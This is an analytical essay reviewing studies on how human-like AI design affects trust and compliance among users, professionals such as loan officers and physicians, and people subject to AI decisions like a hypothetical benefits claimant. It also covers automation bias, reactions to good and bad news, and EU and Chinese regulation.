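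Maier and colleagues compared an AI with people, not a human-like AI with a plain one, so their experiment can't show what effect Anna's name and photograph would have. It does count against one simple version of the claim, that people trust advisers for being human, because the AI did better than the human advisers even though everyone who used it knew it was an AI. Only 64% of those with a human adviser believed they had been talking to a human, but the main results were the same when the researchers looked only at those who did.

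The AI probably did better than the human advisers because it wrote more, an average of 525 words per conversation compared with about 65, and was much more likely to offer facts about the charity and reasons for its recommendation. The same qualities made language models persuasive in the large study of political attitudes, and the bank could add them to the printed line.

Other experiments show that advice can change behaviour when it clearly favours one course of action. Maier and colleagues cite research by Leib and others in which advice that encouraged dishonesty made people more dishonest, whether it came from an AI or a person. They also cite a study in which people behaved more generously in economic games after human advice than after AI advice. The source therefore matters in some settings but not others, and researchers can't tell from a rating of the source what its advice encourages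 or whether the person needed it.

Ratings and behaviour can even move in opposite directions. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, where a warm manner made no detectable difference to decisions, people who said they were more familiar with AI thought the assistant less competent but were more likely to adopt its position on the flood-barrier budget. They may have followed the advice because it suited their own view of the budget, or they may have overrated their ability to judge it. If a bank's officers behaved the same way, a survey of their trust in Anna would mislead the bank about which of them relied on it most.

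### What the AI asks for

Whether people comply may also depend on what they are asked to do. In a team game, for example, a player might collect supplies when a virtual instructor tells them to, but refuse when it later tells them to abandon a teammate.

The player gives up almost nothing by collecting supplies, so might do it just as readily if the order came as a line of text. The order to abandon a teammate would better test whether the instructor's face or voice makes a difference, because the player has a reason to refuse.

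Requests at the bank differ in the same way. An officer will probably accept "Check the payslips again" from either Anna or a printed line, because it takes two minutes and nobody could object. Accepting "Decline" for a customer whom a colleague has spent a month bringing in would hurt the officer's own team. To find out whether human-like design changes what officers do, the bank would need to test both versions on recommendations like the second, including some that it knows to be wrong.

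## Whether the findings hold for people subject to AI decisions

A test on a bank's loan officers would leave out the customers whose loans they decline. Those customers can't ignore the AI's recommendation once an officer has acted on it. Most people in the research on human-like AI were volunteers or customers who could stop using the AI if they disliked it. It is unclear how well their reactions predict those of someone waiting for a decision on a loan, a job, a benefit or a treatment.

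### One benefits claim, three positions

Suppose Maria hurts her back, has to stop work and wants to claim a disability benefit. She asks a chatbot on the benefits office's website which form to fill in. At this point she is a user asking for advice, and trusting the chatbot means being willing to act on its answer. If she has doubts, she can phone the office or ask a charity instead.

Tom, a caseworker, opens Maria's claim and finds that an AI system recommends refusing it because her medical evidence is too old. He is acting on advice about someone else. For him, trust means being willing to accept the recommendation without reading the evidence himself. Mayer and colleagues defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, and Tom is not very vulnerable here. He may get a complaint if he wrongly refuses the claim, while Maria will be unable to pay her rent.

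Maria is an affected person when she receives the refusal letter, which gives her no advice to follow. Trust therefore has to mean something else, such as believing that the decision is correct, that the office treated her fairly, or that somebody would read her appeal properly. The nearest thing to compliance is not appealing. If she doesn't appeal, she may have accepted the decision, but she may also be in too much pain to fill in another form, or not know that she can appeal.

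*A Review of Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lockey, Gillespie and colleagues, 2021) concluded that little was known about how different groups are vulnerable when they trust AI. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2023) found 1,156 articles that measured trust in AI. It left out studies of trust in the organisation providing the AI, which made sense for its purpose. But Maria's view of the decision probably depends more on what she thinks of the benefits office than of its software.

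### Whether the results carry over

The argument for applying the research to people like Maria needs at least five premises:

- Affected people respond to human-like design in the same way as volunteers.
- The effects are similar when much more is at stake.
- The effects don't depend on being free to walk away.
- The outcomes researchers measured in volunteers are the ones that matter for affected people.
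- The systems are alike.

If one of these is false, human-like design might still influence Maria, but experiments on volunteers would be poor evidence that it does.

Claimants probably differ from volunteers in ways that affect how they see machines. According to Epley's theory, loneliness and a wish for control make people more likely to anthropomorphise, and someone who is ill, out of work and waiting for a decision may well have more of both. Reani and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and McGill in which gambling machines with human eyes seemed riskier to people who felt they had little power, and less risky to people who felt powerful. A volunteer can stop at any time, while Maria depends on the office for her income, so the same design might reassure the volunteer and alarm her. This is a guess based on gambling machines, but it means the effect could differ in direction as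 well as size between volunteers and claimants.

Research on patients gives some evidence that the findings extend to people subject to AI decisions. A review of trust in healthcare AI, *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, found four articles on human-like systems. All four reported that patients place more trust in robots and chatbots that have human-like traits. In one of them, human-likeness affected what people intended to do only indirectly, through trust. However, a patient deciding whether to use a health chatbot is still a user, and is in a different position from someone whose treatment an AI has recommended refusing.

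Higher stakes could make the effects either weaker or stronger. Blut and colleagues pooled "critical services" such as hotel booking, ticketing and banking, so their results are limited evidence about how people respond to losing a benefit. Two-route theories of persuasion imply that a name and a photograph matter less when people care a lot about the outcome. But someone facing the loss of a benefit may be too tired or frightened to think the decision through, and then the name and photograph might matter more.

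Use intention, one of the most common measures, assumes that people can choose whether to use a system. Maria can't, because there is only one benefits office, so it makes little sense to ask whether she would use its system again. AIhub's *benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision making* (2023) describes research by Schaap and others, who concluded that people accept automated decisions because of the benefits and the control they have, not because of who or what decides. If control matters that much, findings from people who have it are a poor guide to how people like Maria will respond.

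The studies also measure the wrong outcomes for Maria. She needs to understand the decision, notice any mistake in it and get the money she is entitled to, and ratings of a system measure none of this. Even among users, a design can change ratings without measurably changing decisions. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), an AI helped people to diagnose themselves, speaking in either a human-like or a machine-like voice. People rated the two voices very differently on human-likeness, warmth and trust. But the voice made no measurable difference to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, whereas the direction of the AI's recommendation did. People rated both voices as fairly artificial, so a more lifelike voice might have had an effect. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people consulted a panel of three AI advisers. Giving the advisers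 faces, names and a conversational tone did not significantly change how accurate people's decisions were on any of the tasks.

The systems differ too. Volunteers mostly talked to an AI, but Maria's only contact with the AI that assessed her claim may be a letter, which has no voice or face to make more human. The office could sign the letter "Anna", or have a chatbot called Anna explain the refusal. But Anna would only be passing on another program's recommendation, and Maria could like Anna without having any reason to trust the recommendation.

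### Drivers who follow an app

Uber and Lyft drivers show how people can follow a system's instructions for reasons unrelated to how human it seems. For *Working with Machines*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015) interviewed 21 drivers in 13 American cities about the software that assigned them passengers, showed them where fares were high and tracked their performance.

Drivers had about 15 seconds to accept a request from the app. The map was so zoomed in that drivers who didn't know the area might not be able to tell in time where the passenger was. Drivers who didn't want the job had to let the time run out, and each missed request lowered their acceptance rate. A low rate could lead to a review or removal from the platform. Lee and colleagues concluded that the limited information, the short time limit and the acceptance rate together reinforced drivers' cooperation, an explanation that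 doesn't rely on humanlike features such as a name, a face or small talk.

The same app showed drivers the areas where high demand had raised fares, to encourage them to go there. Drivers faced no penalty for ignoring this information, and more than half of those interviewed said it did not influence them. The app presumably seemed no more human when it assigned passengers than when it displayed fares, so human-likeness can't explain why drivers followed the assignments more than the fare information. The penalties probably explain much of the difference, but the fare information was also unreliable, because high fares could disappear before a driver arrived.

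Drivers also cared whether an assignment made sense. One had accepted passengers as far as 17 miles away because so few other drivers were working. Another rejected a request from more than ten minutes away because the driver believed three others were much closer and assumed the system had made a mistake. A short explanation might have changed that driver's mind. Some drivers avoided assignments without refusing them. To take a break without losing a guaranteed hourly payment, they left the app on and parked between other drivers' cars so that no requests would reach them.

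These interviews can't show how common any of this was, and they included no comparison group of drivers with a more human-like app. But *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, a nine-month study of Uber drivers, similarly found that the company's control over drivers depends on their having less information and power than the company has. Benk and colleagues discuss such cases as "reliance without trust". Maria would be in much the same position if the office stopped her payments whenever she missed an appointment its software had booked.

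### Good news and bad news

Experiments in which a company decides something about its customers come closer to Maria's situation. In *Thumbs Up or Down*, Yalcin, Lim and colleagues compared decisions by an algorithm with decisions by a person in ten studies. Contrary to managers' predictions, people whose applications were accepted reacted less positively if an algorithm had made the decision, while for people who were rejected it made less difference who had decided.

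*How Do Customers React When Their Requests Are Evaluated by Algorithms?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, gives the researchers' explanation. People like to take credit for success, which is easier if a person seems to have recognised their merits than if an algorithm has reduced them to numbers. After a rejection, people want to blame someone or something else, and accusing a person of bias works as well as accusing an algorithm of ignoring what is special about them.

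In one study, people thought better of a company when the algorithm that accepted their application was more human-like and called "Sam". Telling people that an employee oversaw the algorithm did little to improve their reactions. These results are about people's opinions of the company, so they don't show whether a human-like algorithm would make a rejected applicant less likely to ask for a review.

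Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2022), in *Bad News?*, found that when an offer was worse than people expected, they were more likely to accept it, and more satisfied, if it came from an AI than from a person. Their example of such an offer is a taxi passenger being quoted three times the original price for the return trip. When an offer was better than expected, people responded more favourably if it came from a person. Garvey and colleagues think this is because people don't believe that machines are selfish or kind, so they neither punish an AI for a bad offer nor reward it for a good one.

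Lebrun (2025) found some support for this explanation in a car-buying simulation with 855 people. Participants saw a robot seller as less self-interested than a human one, so they suspected fewer hidden drawbacks in its offers.

Making an AI more human-like makes its intentions seem stronger. Garvey and colleagues found that when an offer was better than expected, people responded better to a more human-like robot than to a machine-like one. By the same reasoning, a more human-like robot should get more of the blame for a bad offer. They advise companies to make AI more or less human-like depending on the situation.

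The findings on bad news seem to conflict, since people reacted less badly to a bad offer when it came from AI, but not to a rejection. This may be because a person who charges a high price profits from it and so looks greedy, whereas someone who rejects an application may gain nothing. A rejection is also a judgement about the applicant. Maria's refusal resembles both cases, because it saves the government money and implies that she could be working.

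In *Blame the Bot*, Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues varied how human-like a chatbot was and how angry its customers were. In one experiment, 197 people imagined that a camera they had bought for a trip had arrived broken. To make some of them angrier, their version of the story included a late delivery and frustrating phone calls. Everyone then asked for help from either "the Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie", a chatbot that had a picture and called itself "I". The angrier customers gave Jamie 2.09 stars out of five, compared with 2.58 for the plain version. The calmer ones gave Jamie 3.44 and the plain version 3.16, a difference that could be due to chance.

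Further experiments suggest that human-like design raised people's expectations. In one, people expected more of Jamie than of the plain version before the conversation (5.50 compared with 4.94 out of 7) but did not rate its help any higher afterwards. In another, everyone read the story meant to cause anger, and Jamie's human-like features lowered people's opinion of the company when the outcome was unclear, but not when the chatbot solved the problem. The harm also disappeared when Jamie warned people not to get their hopes too high because "I'm just a bot". The explanation that raised expectations caused the harm is less certain than the harm itself, because a test of whether those expectations mattered more to angry customers than to calm ones was not significant.

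Crolic and colleagues also analysed 461,689 conversations with a phone company's chatbot, which had a name and a cartoon picture of a young woman. Among customers whose messages showed anger, satisfaction was lower for those who addressed the chatbot by name more often. This analysis shows only a correlation, because everyone saw the same chatbot and customers chose whether to use its name. Customers also rated only about 7.5% of the conversations.

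Bad news can also make people sad. In a version of the camera experiment designed to make people sad instead of angry, participants gave Jamie 2.53 stars and the plain chatbot 1.90. An angry claimant and a sad one might therefore respond to the same chatbot in opposite ways.

People may also be less forgiving when a human-like algorithm makes a mistake. *Study suggests consumers are less forgiving of brand failures*, a press release reposted by TherapyToronto, reports this finding from Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi's research on companies whose algorithms had caused harm.

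On this evidence, human-like design helps mainly when people get what they want or are sad, and it can backfire when they are angry. Contrary to the usual claim, an organisation that wanted people to accept bad decisions quietly might do better to use a system that doesn't seem human. However, these studies were of customers, who can often go elsewhere, and a broken camera is much less serious than losing the rent money.

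### Authenticity

Maria may object to a machine judging her at all. *Comment on “Algorithms and Authenticity” by Arthur S. Jago* (Carroll and O'Connor, 2022) summarises research by Jago that suggests why. People saw algorithms as less authentic than humans, mostly because algorithms seemed to lack moral authenticity. People don't mind an algorithm doing analysis, but are less happy when they think the task requires values and moral principles. Deciding whether Maria's pain is bad enough to excuse her from work is partly a moral judgement, unlike adding up her payments, which is analysis.

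Giving an AI a name and a face may not be the best way to deal with this objection. Jago, Carroll and Mariana Lin compared human-like features with "origin stories" about the people who create an AI. Beyer (2022) describes an experiment in which some participants read that a famous Stanford computer scientist had put a lot of thought into an AI called Cyrill. They rated the expected authenticity of its work 5.18 out of 7, higher than other participants did. The origin story still had the stronger effect when the researchers called the AI with the story just "this AI" and made the AI without the story more human-like.

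The benefits office could tell Maria that experienced caseworkers wrote the rules its system applies. This would be more relevant than a first name, but it could also mislead her, because thoughtful people can design a system that misreads medical records. Authenticity also doesn't improve every judgment people make about an algorithm's work. In another of the experiments, people who read about the artist behind an algorithm's painting were willing to pay more for it, but were no more likely to think a university should display it in a museum.

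### Professionals who act on AI advice

A test of Tom's position, like the one for the bank's officers, would need to include some wrong advice, because a manner that adapts to emotions could make inaccurate advice harder to question. It may also make accurate advice easier to understand and accept. Bae, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who evaluated an empathic AI system for clinical decisions, accept both points in *Authors’ Reply*, as do Sorin and Klang, whose letter about the evaluation it answers. The evaluation compared ways of delivering explanations and did not measure appropriate reliance, so it can't show how large either effect is.

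Professionals can also rely too much on AI regardless of how human it seems, a tendency called automation bias. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions about cases both on their own and with advice from a language model. The advice raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when physicians had the right answer and the model gave a wrong one, they kept theirs only about 65% of the time.

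Citations seemed to make the advice more convincing whether or not it was right. Physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time when it came with a supporting citation and 34% when it did not. Physicians who had been right resisted incorrect advice 35% of the time when it had a citation and 92% when it did not. When a physician and the model give different answers and one of them is right, a citation therefore raises the chance of a correct final answer by 43 percentage points if the model is right and lowers it by 57 points if the physician is right. Overall, citations help only if the model is right in more than 57% of such cases.

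This calculation assumes that the citations caused the differences, but the questions where the model had a citation may have differed in other ways. The study did not vary how human the system seemed, so it is not evidence that a warmer system would make automation bias worse. It shows that professional training doesn't prevent overreliance, and that an entirely impersonal cue can accompany heavy overreliance.

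Having a professional in charge may not reassure the affected person either. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a physician as less competent, trustworthy and empathic if the description mentioned that the physician used AI. Their willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 points to 3.15 if the physician used AI for treatment, and to 3.32 if the physician used it only for administration. Maria could therefore lose trust in Tom for using his system, even if he comes to trust it more.

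*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabarian and Henkel with real job applicants. A firm received 70,884 applications, and the researchers randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to an interview with a person, an interview with an AI or a choice between the two. Compared with human interviews, AI interviews led to more job offers, more people starting work and more of them staying in the short term. Human recruiters still evaluated the candidates and decided whom to hire.

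The experiment is good evidence that AI interviews can work for real applicants in a real firm, which short laboratory experiments can't provide. But it didn't test whether making the AI interviewer more or less human-like changed the result. The AI might have asked better or more consistent questions. The experiment also didn't vary who made the hiring decision, and an applicant may be happy to talk to an AI but still object if it rejects them.

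### Whether acceptance shows that a decision is fair

Suppose a benefits office replaces its refusal letters with a warm, human-like AI called Anna that explains each refusal, and appeals fall by half. Appeals could have fallen because Anna explains the decisions better or because it makes people less inclined to challenge them, so the drop alone wouldn't show that people find the decisions fairer.

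Some invented figures show the difference. Suppose the office refuses 1,000 claims, of which it should have approved 100:

| | Letter | Anna mainly soothes | Anna mainly explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals against correct refusals (of 900) | 90 | 45 | 18 |
| Appeals against wrong refusals (of 100) | 40 | 20 | 47 |
| All appeals | 130 | 65 | 65 |
| Wrong refusals that nobody challenges | 60 | 80 | 53 |

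Appeals fall by half in both cases. If Anna mainly soothes people, 20 more of them fail to challenge the decision and lose money they are entitled to. If she mainly explains, fewer people appeal without good reason and more people with a good case appeal. The office can't tell which has happened by counting appeals or asking people how satisfied they are. It would have to review a random sample of unchallenged refusals.

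There is a reasonable case for a human-like manner, though many of its benefits don't require a system to seem human. It could help people understand a decision, especially if they find official letters difficult. It could also improve access. Haider, Prabha and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Physician Avatars for Patient Education*, studied an AI likeness of a surgeon that explains what to do after an operation, and a system of this kind could answer patients at any hour. Courtesy also matters for its own sake, particularly if people feel that algorithms reduce them to numbers. But a plain chatbot can also explain politely, at any hour, what "insufficient medical evidence" means.

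The main argument against a human-like manner is that people may challenge fewer mistakes. The customer experiments make this less certain, because angry people responded worse to a human-like chatbot, and anger could lead to more appeals. Garvey and colleagues also ask whether it is appropriate to use plainly machine-like AI to get around people's resistance to poor offers. Either design can therefore be objectionable if an organisation chooses it to discourage people from challenging its decisions. Maria did not agree to the design, and she can't avoid it by going to another office.

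Human-like design can also confuse people about who is responsible for a decision. Crolic and colleagues cite research in which people held human-like machines accountable for their actions, but a machine can't be disciplined or give evidence at an appeal hearing. Someone who wants to challenge a decision needs the name of an official who can change it, and if an AI signs the decision letter "Anna", they might mistake it for that official.

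### Current rules

Yalcin and her colleagues found that when a company didn't say who had made a decision, people responded as if a person had. People react more warmly to being accepted by a person than by an algorithm, so a company could get the warmer reaction by not disclosing that it used an algorithm.

The European Union's AI Act has different rules for users, professionals and people affected by AI decisions. Providers must ensure that people who deal directly with an AI system know it is one, unless this is obvious. "High-risk" systems include many of those used for public benefits, credit scoring and hiring. Providers must design these so that the professionals overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias and overrule the system. Organisations that use high-risk systems to make or support decisions about people must tell those people so. The duties for high-risk systems do not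 yet apply.

These rules would stop Maria from mistaking Anna for an official, but they wouldn't remove every effect of human-like design. Participants in many of the experiments were told they were dealing with software, so any effects occurred despite disclosure. Making Tom aware of automation bias may also not help much if his system's manner makes its mistakes harder to question. The Act sets no specific limit on how human a decision system may seem, although it bans manipulative or deceptive techniques likely to cause significant harm.

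In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft measures on AI services that imitate human personality and interact with people emotionally. The draft would require providers to remind users that they are not dealing with a human, and to step in when users show signs of dependence. These protections suit companion chatbots but would do little for someone whose only contact with an AI system is a letter refusing her claim.
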